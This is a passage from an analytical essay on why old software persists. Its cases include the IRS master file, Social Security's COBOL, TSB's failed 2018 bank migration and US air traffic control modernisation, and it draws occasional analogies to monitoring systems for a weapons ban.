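By then the IRS had paused the modernisation programme around the engine. GAO dates the pause to March 2025 and reports that the agency later drafted nine new initiatives to replace the 23 existing programmes. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that the agency lost over 2,600 IT employees, or 31%, during the year. An employee quoted in Government Executive's *Job cuts could throw a wrench in the IRS's plan to modernize* (2025) said that systems were breaking and took days to fix, since "no one is left who knows how". Even a new rewrite in a popular language can lose its experts, and another employee expected the new engine to be hard to maintain because a central supplier's contract was ending.

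The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* from spring 2026 reports that Runs 12 and 15 have worked consistently in Java since mid-2025. The agency has converted several of the runs that prepare transactions for posting, but others are still in assembly, and it has not begun work on the runs that finalise accounts. It has not retired the master file, which is now a mixture of old and new code.

In 2021 the target date was 2030. GAO reported in January 2023 that the date was unknown because the IRS had suspended essential projects and moved their staff to other work. By April 2023 the target was fiscal year 2028. Michael Faulkender, who was acting commissioner for part of 2025, still gave 2028 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, though he joked that the IRS had been five years from modernisation for 35 years. He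 also argued that finishing no longer requires updating all the old code. Since AI can now work in the old languages, he said, "we actually don't need to update code that actually works". On that view, AI could make the old code last longer by removing one of the main reasons to replace it.

The $2 billion is hard to justify by savings on upkeep. The IRS spent $98 million in fiscal year 2025 on operating and maintaining its tax account systems, so $2 billion would have paid for about twenty years of that work. The comparison is rough, since the $98 million covers more than the master file and leaves out the mainframes. The agency instead calls the modernisation "fundamentally an operational risk mitigation", because new staff increasingly don't know the old languages and the few who do are old enough to retire. Tax Notes' *IRS Properly Monitoring Code Conversion Project, TIGTA Says* adds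 that it can take years to become proficient in the assembly code.

So far the service has held up better than these warnings might suggest. The IRS reports three filing seasons in a row without an outage caused by its infrastructure. In the 2026 season it processed about 98% of the 177 million returns it received, roughly the same share as the year before, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. But there were problems that checking only whether the system was running would have missed. The agency had lost experienced staff who buy IT, updates to its paper-processing systems came late, and paper returns took longer.

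### Social Security's COBOL

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, depends on far more COBOL, with over 60 million lines. Walsh recalls that the agency had to rehire retired employees to maintain these programs. In 2017 it planned to modernise its core systems over about five years, but turned to other projects during the pandemic.

In March 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to move the Social Security Administration's code off COBOL within months. It is unclear how far the plan got. Social Security has about 300 times as many lines of code as the two IRS runs that took nine years, and a mistake could stop payments that people live on. The work would not necessarily take 300 times as long, because COBOL is easier to read than assembly and a larger team can work faster.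 But a few months would have left little time to run the old and new versions together until their results agreed, which was the step that most visibly delayed the IRS.

### The systems most in need of replacement

Other federal agencies also rely on old systems. For its July 2025 review, GAO asked 24 large agencies to name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69 in total. GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, programming language, supplier support, security risk and operating cost, and selected the 11 that scored highest. These were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Some had security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without replacing the system.

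Those ages are weak evidence of how long government software usually lasts. Agencies nominated their worst systems, and GAO then gave points for age, so the list was bound to favor old systems. It excluded systems that agencies had replaced after ten years.

An earlier list gives a better idea of the rate of replacement, because one can follow it forward in time. In June 2019 GAO named ten systems as most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 agencies had finished three, which FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* places at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. If the hazard was constant, losing three out of ten in 5.7 years implies a rate of

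−ln(0.7) / 5.7 ≈ 0.063

or about 6% a year, which would give such a system an even chance of lasting another eleven years. With only ten systems, the true rate could easily be half or double that. It is still a striking figure for systems that auditors had publicly singled out and that their owners agreed they should replace. Of the other seven, the Department of Health and Human Services expected to need another decade for its system, and the Department of Homeland Security had set no date.

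Only three of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had a complete plan, with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what would happen to the old system. Two had no plan. In the interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh explains that leaving out the decision about the old system can be expensive, because an agency that never switches it off ends up maintaining both systems. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring complete plans, but as of February 2026 Congress had not done so. Members of the House have introduced a bill on the subject, the Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026 (H.R. 8408).

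The 80% of federal IT spending that goes to operation and maintenance covers new systems as well as old ones, though people often cite it as the cost of old software. The ten systems on the 2019 list cost about $337 million a year to run, less than half a percent of the roughly $80 billion the government spends on existing systems. Even very old systems can be cheap to run compared with the value of what they do, which is one reason they survive.

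A fund that Congress set up to pay for modernisation has had similar results. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (July 2026) found that the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven of these had saved a total of $13.5 million. Altogether, 24 projects are expected to save $1.06 billion, nearly all of it in fiscal year 2027 or later. But of the six completed projects that were expected to save money, four had missed their savings targets or were on course to miss them, partly because migration cost more than planned. Another 37 projects were never expected to save money and had other aims, such as better security.

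Under the replacement rule, the saving in upkeep is often too small or too uncertain to justify the project. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that modernising some of its systems may cost more than the projected cost of maintaining them. The case for replacement then depends on avoiding a breakdown, which is hard to value before one happens. Walsh reports, for example, that a hardware failure in the State Department's old systems in June 2015 stopped visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas.

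### New tax law in old code

The old code has not stopped Congress from changing tax law. The team that maintains the master file adds each change to the code as part of its ordinary work. Under the IRS plan for 2026 and 2027, the team is to implement the large 2025 tax law while converting assembly runs to Java. The two runs it has already converted belong to the part of the system "where most tax laws are embedded", according to a contracting notice on OrangeSlices AI. So the rules changed most in the part of the code that was hard to replace.

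This is possible because the authority to change the rule lies outside the software. When Congress passes a law, the IRS has to make its system comply, however awkward the code is. Owners who were unwilling to replace a program could still edit it.

The IRS could keep up with changes in the law by adding to its software, but the additions made the whole system harder to use and to replace. Faulkender said that whenever Congress created a new programme within the tax code, the IRS built a separate system for it that could not communicate with the others. A customer service agent may now have to piece together a single tax return from about 18 systems. The agency expects modern code to let it carry out new tax laws faster, which implies that the old code slows this work down.

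Replacing code can also preserve the old program's mistakes. The new engine's outputs had to match the old ones, which made the old program the standard of correctness. If it had misread a provision in 1975 and nobody had noticed, an exact copy in Java would misread it too. The comparison did turn up problems in the master file's own logic and data, so a migration can expose such errors, but the test itself measures only whether the new system agrees with the old one. If the states behind the weapons ban replaced their detection software in this way, they might carry over a mistaken threshold and take the new test results as evidence that it was correct.

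The evidence is also biased. The statute book contains the laws that Congress passed, including many that were awkward to program, but not the proposals that officials dropped because the computers could not handle them. Such cases are rarely documented, which makes the unemployment payments of 2020 a useful example.

### The flat $600 of 2020

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the US economy, Congress added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. The states pay these benefits, each through its own computer system, and usually replace only part of a worker's lost wages. Some lawmakers wanted to make up the difference. Congress reportedly chose a flat amount instead because the Labor Department had advised that many state systems were too old to calculate a percentage for each worker in time. It set the amount to bring the average recipient close to full pay.

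A flat sum that replaces the average worker's lost wages is too high or too low for most people. In a hypothetical state that replaced half of wages, with no upper limit, a worker who had earned $500 a week would get $250 from the state and $600 from the supplement, or 170% of the old wage. One who had earned $2,000 would get $1,600, or 80%. Only somebody who had earned exactly $1,200 would get the same income as before. In practice, the economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76% of eligible workers could draw more in benefits than they had lost in wages. Whether this discouraged people from returning to work became one of the main arguments over renewing the supplement.

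The evidence does not show that old code dictated the policy. The states already calculated the basic benefit from past wages, so a wage-based payment was possible in principle. Some lawmakers may also have preferred a flat payment because it was quicker to explain and more generous to the low-paid. Officials gave their advice under great pressure, before any state had tried the alternative.

Later events suggest that the constraint was real but mostly one of time. That summer, Senate Republicans proposed moving to a supplement based on 70% of previous wages. The association of state workforce agencies told Congress that most states would need eight to twenty weeks or more to reprogram their systems. A five-month wait is short for a permanent reform, but it can outlast an emergency, or at least the political agreement to fund emergency payments. The proposal did not become law, and when Congress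 revived the supplement in December, it again chose a flat amount, this time $300.

The slowest systems also mattered more than the typical one, because a national rule had to work in every state. A weapons ban among many countries could have the same problem. For example, its members might want to replace a fixed limit on shipments with one that varied with each country's legitimate industrial needs. If a few of them ran old software that could only compare a shipment with a single number, the others would have to wait for them, accept different rules in different countries, or settle for another fixed limit. The members might go years without adopting the better rule, even though they would all still have the legal power to do so.

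## Bank systems and the failed TSB migration of 2018

Banks also run on programs written decades ago, and their customers notice a failure within minutes. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved almost all its customers to a new system in one weekend. Two regulators and a law firm later investigated what went wrong, so this failed replacement is unusually well documented.

### What a core banking system does

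A core banking system keeps the ledger, the record of what each customer has or owes. It checks whether an account can cover a payment, records the payment, works out interest and fees, and passes the results to cash machines, apps and other banks. At Barclays (2025), for example, one mainframe supports deposits, overdrafts and debit cards in the UK.

Many banks still do part of this work in overnight batches, as the IRS does with tax accounts. The order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a customer with £50 receives £100 and pays out £120 on the same day. The account ends at £30 in either order, but if the program records the outgoing payment first, the account is temporarily £70 overdrawn and the customer may owe a fee.

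Even a simple savings account needs rules for calculating interest beyond the stated rate. For example, an account that pays 3% a year on £1,000 earns £2.55 in a 31-day month if the program divides the year into 365 days, and £2.54 if it uses 366 because of a leap year. If the program rounds each day's interest to the nearest penny, the account earns only £2.48. A bank that has sold savings accounts for fifty years may have used all three methods, some of them for accounts it stopped offering long ago but customers still hold, so the program may be the only complete statement of the rules.

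Mergers make this worse, because each one brings in another bank's programs. In evidence to Parliament in January 2019, TSB argued that mergers have left almost every bank with several interconnected platforms, and that fewer and fewer engineers know them. It added that nobody can be completely sure what a change will do without testing it live. TSB was explaining its own failure, but the IRS's experience supports the point.

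### How much COBOL is still in use

Articles about old bank software often say that 220 billion lines of COBOL are still in use, a figure that is over twenty years old. IBM, which sells the mainframes that much of this code runs on, describes that many lines as "in active use today". *5,000,000,000 per Year* (2004), a blog post, attributes the figure to the head of a company that converted old software, who credited the research firm Gartner. He also said that programmers were adding five billion lines a year.

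The blog Cobsolete, which is openly hostile to COBOL, traces figures of this kind to a misreading. In 1995 Gartner projected that repairing programs for the year 2000 would cost $1 a line, or $300 billion in total. People took this to mean that the world had 300 billion lines of code, then applied a finding that 50–60% of code was COBOL, which gives 150 to 180 billion lines. But that finding came from a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users, who were far more likely than other computer users to have COBOL. This roughly explains the figure's origin, but not why people settled on 220 billion.

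Woodie (2022), in *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of ‘Legacy’ Assets*, reports a much larger estimate of 775 to 850 billion lines, from a survey commissioned by Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools. The researchers extrapolated from the survey answers using estimates of market size, and they did not disclose how many people had answered. Fortune (2023) gave a range of 220 to 800 billion and credited OpenText, which had bought Micro Focus earlier that year, so the top of the range probably comes from the same survey.

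The estimates are inconsistent. If the world had 220 billion lines in 2004, gained five billion a year and never deleted any, it would have had 310 billion in 2022, less than half of what the survey found. Even 220 billion lines would also require a surprising number of very large users, about 3,700 organisations with as much COBOL as the US Social Security Administration. *220 Billion Lines of COBOL?* (2009) makes a similar objection, citing an insurer whose supposedly big system had one million lines.

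The totals are therefore not reliable even to within a factor of four. The number of lines is also a poor guide to how hard a system is to replace, as the IRS found with its two central runs. The evidence that banks depend on old code is better. Lyndon Nelson, then deputy head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, told MPs in 2019 that financial firms used legacy systems extensively. According to QA Financial, Nelson said some were still writing over code from the 1970s.

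### Why TSB had to leave Lloyds' computers

The system TSB was trying to leave belonged to Lloyds Banking Group. Lloyds had received state aid in the financial crisis, and the European Commission approved the aid on condition that Lloyds split off part of its business. That part became TSB, which began trading under its own name in 2013. To open quickly, TSB rented the Lloyds computer platform it already ran on. The rental could last until 2024, with no right to renew. In the meantime Lloyds, now a competitor, controlled the cost, timing and design of every change TSB wanted to make.

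The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the old platform as stable and resilient. TSB still had to leave because its right to use the platform would run out. The states behind the weapons ban could face the same problem if some of them relied on monitoring systems owned by a rival state. The rival could delay changes they needed or end the service without breaking the treaty or altering the software.

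TSB could move to a copy of the Lloyds platform run by another company (a carve-out) or migrate to a different platform. Outside advisers recommended the copy in December 2014, and the board agreed. Then the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid. It had already moved seven banks onto its own platform, Proteo, and expected that moving TSB would save about £160 million a year. After Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, the plan changed to moving TSB onto a new British version of Proteo.

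Sabadell's earlier migrations were less relevant to TSB than they appeared. In those, it had moved data onto a platform that was already working, or had created a platform with few changes to its functions. For TSB it had to build new software for an unfamiliar market and install it in new data centres. The managers also set the deadline first, at the end of 2017, and then planned the tasks to fit it. When they had to postpone the move, TSB acknowledged that the original date had been "based on very little information".

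### Moving everyone in one weekend

TSB moved some functions early, including cash machines and its mobile app, but chose for several reasons to move nearly all its customers and their data at once. Moving customers in groups would have cost more and required two rival companies to run parts of the same bank together, and TSB believed that Lloyds would resist. Customers whose current accounts moved before their mortgages would also have been unable to see both in one place. These were serious difficulties, but TSB's board never discussed the choice in depth, according to a review it commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May, as reported by Tech Monitor.

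The move was also irreversible. On 10 April 2018 the board agreed to give Lloyds formal notice that TSB was leaving by migration, which meant giving up the right to a copy of the old platform. Lloyds' system would be disabled for TSB very soon after the data had moved. The replacement rule depends on the old system surviving a failed attempt, but TSB would have only the new system, even if it did not work.

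That made the tests very important, and the most damaging gap was in the testing of the data centres. The new platform used two, which were supposed to be identical and share the work, so that either could carry on if the other failed. Around the end of February, TSB's IT staff accepted a proposal from Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, to load-test only one of them, to avoid disrupting live services that the other was already supporting. The staff treated the decision as purely technical, so they neither recorded it nor raised it with senior managers. But the two centres had been set up differently. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat their customers, concludes that testing both would probably have revealed the problem.

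TSB took some care in preparing for the migration. TSB (2019) reports that it held nine successful rehearsals and early moves, and that more than 1,600 employees took part in a pilot. The final recommendation to the board was 972 pages long. But testing finished only the day before the decision, and SABIS's letter about its readiness consisted partly of expectations about work it had not yet completed. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 defects still open when the system went live. TSB reached a similar total but argued that only 98 were related to the migration. The law firm rejected TSB's method of excluding the rest.

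### What failed, and what it cost

The new services opened on the evening of Sunday 22 April. About 40 customers soon reported that they could see other people's finances, usually those of relatives, and TSB shut down digital banking from 7pm until 2am. On Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. For customers who did get in, 59% of attempted payments failed on the website and 48% failed on the app.

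People who could not log in telephoned instead. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls than usual, but by 2pm it had received 69,000 calls, and a configuration fault left it with only about a quarter of its planned telephone lines. Callers who reached the queue waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Others went to branches, where the software kept crashing. The telephones and branches were meant as alternatives to digital banking, but they relied on the same new platform and failed at the same time.

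TSB reports that it transferred every account "to the penny", and the regulators agree that the data migration succeeded, but customers could not access their money. Checks on the accuracy of the data would have missed this kind of failure. A weapons ban could suffer a similar failure if its members moved every record of declared materials correctly to a new system that inspectors could barely use.

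Access improved greatly on the Thursday, but TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December, almost eight months after the move. Up to 1.9 million customers had lost online access, according to Which? (2018). By April 2019 TSB had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Estimates of the total cost range from £330 million (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*) to £366 million (Tech Monitor). The higher figure equals what Sabadell had hoped to save in about 2.3 years.

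In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, said Abarca had not given enough thought to whether SABIS's readiness needed further investigation before he assured the board that SABIS was ready.

The new platform stayed in use. By January 2019, TSB was reporting that it had half as many systems as before and could change its products in days rather than weeks. The migration may even have been worth its cost over many years, although TSB had obvious reasons to emphasise the benefits.

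### The Commonwealth Bank's slower replacement

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia began replacing its core system in 2008, with the software company SAP and the consultancy Accenture. It moved its accounts in stages, broadly by type of product. Accounts that had not yet moved stayed on the old system, so a fault in one stage did not have to stop the whole bank. By about 2013 the work was largely complete, and the new system could update balances immediately instead of overnight.

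The bank planned to spend A$580 million over four years but eventually spent more than A$1.1 billion, partly because it enlarged the project along the way. Measured against its budget and schedule, the project overran in the way that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe. But the bank was able and willing to keep paying, and neither a lack of money nor a lack of time forced it to launch unfinished software.

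Control of the old system probably mattered most, because it made the other advantages possible. The Commonwealth Bank could keep its old programs running for as long as it liked. TSB needed Lloyds, a competitor, to cooperate for each extra month, and expected little help. Still, TSB's contract allowed it to stay on the Lloyds system until 2024, so the rush to move by 2018 came mainly from its own plans and Sabadell's. Two banks are too few to separate these causes, and the Commonwealth Bank was also much larger and richer than TSB.

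Moving customers in stages limits how many people a fault affects, though it does not make the fault less likely to exist. If TSB had moved 2% of its 5.2 million customers first, the same bad configuration would have affected about 100,000 people, and most of the staff could have concentrated on helping them. Some faults appear only under heavy load, and TSB's pilot missed them, so the groups would have had to grow gradually, and TSB would have needed a way to reverse each move. According to Computer Weekly, IBM, which TSB called in to help with the crisis, described a migration of this kind at another financial firm. The firm ran several trial migrations, reversed them, and then opened the new system to project members, staff and selected customers before anyone else.

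### Whether one failure should worry other banks

If fear of failure keeps old systems in place, a disaster as public as TSB's should make other banks more cautious. Whether that caution is rational depends on how much they already knew about the risk. Suppose a bank's experience is equivalent to having seen ten similar migrations, one of which failed, so it puts the risk at 10%. After one more failure it would have seen two in eleven, and would put the risk at 18%. In the invented example used earlier for the replacement rule, replacement was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below about 17%, so that one failure would reverse the decision. A bank that had seen ten failures in a hundred migrations would raise its estimate only from 10% to 10.9%, and would still replace its system.

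British banks were closer to the first position. At the start of the project, the PRA warned TSB that there were no earlier examples from which to judge how badly a failure would damage the bank's reputation. After TSB's migration failed in 2018, other banks had good reason to raise their estimates of how likely such a failure was and how much it could cost.

But a bank's estimate of its own risk depends on which migrations it regards as similar. If it counts Sabadell's seven earlier migrations along with TSB's, it gets one failure in eight. If it sees TSB's as the first attempt of its kind, it gets one failure in one. A bank that owned its old system, could move customers in stages and could reverse each step would have little reason to treat TSB as a guide to its own chances. It might even conclude that its risk had fallen, since the reports on TSB describe in detail which mistakes to avoid.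 Publicity also distorts the count, because an uneventful migration leads to no parliamentary inquiry and most people never hear of it.

Abarca's fine shows that an executive who approves a replacement may bear part of the blame if it fails. If it succeeds, most of the savings go to the shareholders, perhaps after the executive has left. Keeping the old system can therefore be the safer choice for the executive even if replacing it would be better for the bank. MPs on the Treasury Committee, which oversees financial regulation, raised a similar concern in 2019. In conclusions quoted by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, they warned of "short-sightedness by management teams" and urged regulators not to accept cost or difficulty as an excuse for putting off vital upgrades. They also found that badly managed change was one of the main causes of IT failures.

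Fear of a failed migration could therefore credibly explain why banks keep old systems, but the TSB case doesn't show how much it delays their replacement. Measuring this would require records of the replacements that boards considered and rejected, which banks seldom publish. Without them, outsiders can't easily distinguish fear from a lack of money, a shortage of experts or satisfaction with the old system.

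### The risk of staying put

Banks that keep their old systems have failures as well. In 2025 the Treasury Committee obtained figures from nine large banks and building societies for January 2023 to February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems crashed for over 800 hours in last two years* reports at least 158 IT failures, totalling 803 hours, or about 33 days, across the nine institutions. Even if each failure had stopped an entire bank, the average bank would have been down for about half a percent of the time. However, the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* notes that the total omits two serious payday outages, at Barclays in January 2025 and at Lloyds a few weeks later.

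The Barclays outage began on the morning of 31 January, when a fault in the mainframe's operating system made the machine slower and slower. Barclays told MPs in a letter that 56% of the payments attempted by customers who had logged in to the app or website failed. Only 17% of those customers tried to pay anyone, so about one in ten of them had a payment fail. Debit cards mostly kept working. The app and website came back early the next morning, although there were further problems until about midday.

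This mainframe failure is weak evidence against old code, because the fault was in software that the supplier still supported, and the supplier delivered a repair three weeks later. Barclays also listed 15 earlier incidents that directly affected customers, for a total of 93 hours. It attributed only one, lasting two hours, to the mainframe. The others included faults in databases, networks and security settings. Across the nine institutions, the most common causes were outside suppliers and planned changes to systems, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Upkeep therefore causes many outages, and a bank cannot avoid them simply by keeping its old core system.

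A rough calculation compares the two risks. Barclays expected to pay customers between £5 million and £7.5 million for the January outage, and put compensation for the previous two years' incidents at less than £5 million. At the top of both ranges, that is about £6 million a year. Paying that amount indefinitely would have a present cost of £120 million at a 5% discount rate, about the same as a one-in-three chance of losing the £366 million that TSB lost. On these figures, a bank's fear of a failed migration is not obviously mistaken.

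However, the comparison is incomplete. Compensation is only part of the cost of an outage, a failed migration at Barclays would probably cost more than one at TSB, and a new system would have outages too. The risk of keeping the old system may also grow as experts retire, which two years of compensation payments cannot show.

Banks learn about their failures quickly because millions of people try to use their accounts every day and complain when they can't. A detection system for banned weapons would have no customers to report its failures. If an old system began to miss shipments, or a new one had never worked properly, the people best placed to notice would be those evading the ban, and they wouldn't tell anyone. The member states would have to stage violations to find out. Without such tests, they could easily conclude that keeping the old system carried no risk.

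## US air traffic control and the cost of postponed upkeep

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, cannot close its services for a weekend as TSB could when it moved its customers. Its controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, and every aircraft already in the air needs to land. The agency has been trying to replace its old equipment since 1982, and has had to keep that equipment working the whole time.

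### Four layers that depend on each other

The main rule controllers enforce is a minimum distance between aircraft. At cruising height, two aircraft must normally stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is usually three nautical miles. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so two flying straight at each other would close a five-mile gap in under 20 seconds.

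Controllers need several kinds of equipment to apply this rule. Radar locates each aircraft, and radio carries instructions to the pilot. Telecommunications lines connect the radar and radio sites, many of them remote, to the control centres. Computers in the centres match the radar signals to the flight plans that airlines have filed and draw the result on the controllers' screens. A separate system sends pilots notices of hazards such as closed runways.

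A fault in one layer can make another useless. If a data line fails, the controller's screen may go blank even though the radar is still detecting aircraft. New equipment in one layer also has to work with old equipment in the others until that equipment is replaced. The FAA therefore installs new systems beside the old ones, runs both for a time, and tries to keep the ability to switch back.

### The Advanced Automation System and its successor

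The FAA's first attempt to replace everything went badly. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that under the original 1982 plan, modernisation was expected to cost about $10 billion and deliver its full benefits by the late 1990s. By 1995 the estimate had risen to $36 billion, and the FAA had been forced to cut back the largest component drastically.

That component was the Advanced Automation System, which was supposed to provide new computers, software and workstations for high-altitude centres, approach facilities and airport towers. IBM won the main contract in 1988. The FAA wanted a system that would be down for no more than about three seconds a year, and it kept revising its requirements, including how screens would replace the paper strips controllers used to track flights. The estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the expected delay grew to eight years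 or more. In 1994 the FAA cancelled parts of the programme and scaled back others. It had spent about $2.6 billion, more than half of it on work it could not use.

The failure of the programme meant to retire the old flight-data software kept that software in use for longer. Programmers had written it for IBM machines of the 1960s. The FAA moved it to newer mainframes, known as Host, in the late 1980s, and was still using it after replacing those mainframes in 1999.

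Its eventual replacement, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), had a narrower aim. Lockheed Martin built it for only 20 high-altitude centres. The FAA planned to finish by the end of 2010, but the first centres to use ERAM found serious faults, including flight data attached to the wrong aircraft. They could go back to Host during repairs, an option that TSB had given up. In April 2014 a U-2 spy plane's flight plan used up ERAM's available memory at the Los Angeles centre, and flights in the region had to stop for about an hour. ERAM took over at the last centre in 2015, more than four years late and over $300 million above its original budget.

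### What the FAA found in 138 systems

In 2023, after an outage of the pilot notice system, the FAA rated how sustainable each of its 138 air traffic systems was, from A (worst) to E. Systems rated A had significant shortages of spare parts, too little money for upkeep and little or none for renewal. Those rated B had significant shortfalls in funding or capability. GAO calls both groups unsustainable. Systems rated C, which GAO calls potentially unsustainable, had possible shortfalls but money available for renewal. Of the 138 systems, 51 (37%) were unsustainable and 54 (39%) potentially so. The FAA classed 58 of these 105 as critical to safety and efficiency.

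These grades measure upkeep more than age. Forty of the 105 systems were over 30 years old and six were over 60, but four dated from 2020. The 17 systems that most concerned GAO had a median age of 30 years, and the youngest was two years old, yet it had an A. An owner can evidently neglect a new system too. Still, old systems have problems that money alone may not solve quickly. The FAA had difficulty finding people with the right expertise for 62 of the 105 systems and spare parts for 61. For one discontinued system, technicians were taking apart spares to reuse the components.

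Of those 17 systems, the FAA planned to finish modernising 13 between 2030 and 2035 and had no project under way for the other four. One system was already 50 years old and would be 57 when its replacement was due. Officials told GAO that they had enough backups to avoid a catastrophe. They also said they had finished the ratings too late to use in setting that year's priorities.

Slow planning accounts for part of the wait. Eleven major projects that GAO examined took an average of four years and seven months to set targets for cost, schedule and performance, and that average includes two that still had none. Those two covered the areas where the failures of 2023 and 2025 occurred. One, begun in January 2018, was to modernise aeronautical information, which includes pilot notices. The other, begun that April, was for a new telecommunications network.

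### The damaged file of January 2023

The notice system was about 30 years old, and a government official quoted by The CyberWire (2023) said its update was still six years away. The business aviation association NBAA (2023) had been urging the FAA since 2018 to strengthen the backups.

On 10 January 2023, contract staff accidentally deleted files while trying to correct a mismatch between the live database and its backup, according to the FAA's preliminary review (FAA 2023). The trade publication ch-aviation reports that the system went down briefly that afternoon. The FAA brought in a backup, then restored the main system, which at first seemed to work. By evening it was clear that some of the information was inaccurate. Officials reportedly found the damaged file in the backup as well. Copying data between two databases protects against the loss of one machine, but it can also transfer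 damaged files from one database to the other.

Technicians restarted the system during the night. WNYC's *A damaged file may have caused the outage in an FAA system* (2023) reports that the FAA had a telephone hotline running by 5:58 a.m. as a manual substitute. The FAA then stopped departures nationwide for about two hours. Radar and radio were working, but pilots could not be sure they had heard about every hazard. Airlines cancelled over 1,300 flights and delayed almost 10,000.

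Postponed upkeep explains only part of this, since a contractor can also delete the wrong file from a new database. But the FAA had spent five years planning a replacement without agreeing on its cost or schedule, and meanwhile relied on a system in which one mistake could affect both copies of the data.

### Ninety seconds at Newark

In July 2024 the FAA moved the controllers who guide aircraft into Newark, one of New York's main airports, from Long Island to Philadelphia, hoping to ease a staff shortage. The equipment that processed their radar data stayed on Long Island, so the data had to travel to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines, some of them old copper ones.

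On 28 April 2025 the controllers in Philadelphia lost both radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the main line had failed and the backup had not taken over. An aircraft flying at 250 knots, the normal speed limit below 10,000 feet, covers about six nautical miles in 90 seconds, twice the minimum separation near an airport. No aircraft collided, but the controllers lost radar and radio again early on 9 May, for about as long.

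The consequences lasted much longer than the outages. Several controllers took leave for trauma, which worsened the staff shortage, and the FAA limited flights at Newark for months. It also began replacing copper lines with fibre, added a temporary backup, and planned to process the radar data in Philadelphia.

The FAA had been slow to renew the network, and then made it more important by moving controllers away from the source of their data. This made a fault in the old lines more serious, even if nobody changed the lines themselves. A weapons ban could run into the same trouble if its members closed a regional monitoring office to save money and sent all its data to another country over connections that nobody had improved.

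### The programme announced in 2025

Ten days after the first Newark outage, Duffy announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. The FAA already had a modernisation programme, NextGen, and had spent at least $14 billion on it by 2022. Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* reports an inspector general's finding that NextGen had been scaled back from transforming the system to replacing old parts bit by bit. The FAA had also cancelled NextGen's new voice equipment for controllers, delaying that upgrade by a decade or more.

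Congress gave the new effort $12.5 billion in July 2025. GovExec (2026) reported in April that Duffy put the full cost at over $31 billion. Peraton won a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the work, but by August the FAA was reportedly considering reducing the company's role (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*).

GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) describes two phases of FAA work. The first covers communications, radar, weather and training systems and is due by December 2028. The second, for new software to track aircraft and manage traffic, had no start or end date. The FAA had 11,389 project schedules but no master schedule to combine them, so different teams could arrive at the same site with no plan to limit disruption to controllers.

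The programme's main achievement by late 2026 was new cable. The FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper lines by May, and in November its network contractor, L3Harris, said it had completed more than 70% of the move to fibre, according to Lars Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The radar upgrade was far behind, with 1.6% of installations done and completion due in September 2028, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months*. Hundreds of facilities still use floppy disks for weather and other information, and Phillips (2026) reports in *FAA to finally phase out floppy disks from air traffic control systems* that the FAA needs until 2028 to get rid of them. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* explains that the FAA plans to start using the new control software in high-level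 airspace and expand from there.

The cable work then led to the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. On 13 November 2026 L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a switch from copper to fibre. The router sent out thousands of connection attempts, which overloaded older parts of the network. According to *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (Funk, 2026), radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of 22 regional centres, on both primary and backup lines. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables a system and its backups at once. The FAA stopped departures for more than four hours.

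The parties disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford, the FAA's head, told Congress the cause was a bad installation on a flawed fibre line. Duffy blamed a configuration error and poor monitoring of the network, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. The router's maker believes the router worked as the installer had configured it.

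Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble. That record was limited evidence of safety, because even if one installation in a hundred caused a failure like this, the chance of seeing none in the first 68 would be 0.99^68, or about 50%. Working in small stages did not contain the damage, because the FAA's sites shared a network and a fault at one could spread to most of the country. The Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, could move one group of accounts without endangering the rest.

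An upgrade triggered the outage, but experts told Rose and Hernandez (2026), in *Why the U.S. air traffic control system still relies on an 'antique'*, that the move to fibre was long overdue. Because the FAA had put off that work, it still had to connect new equipment to an old network that could not cope with a flood of messages.

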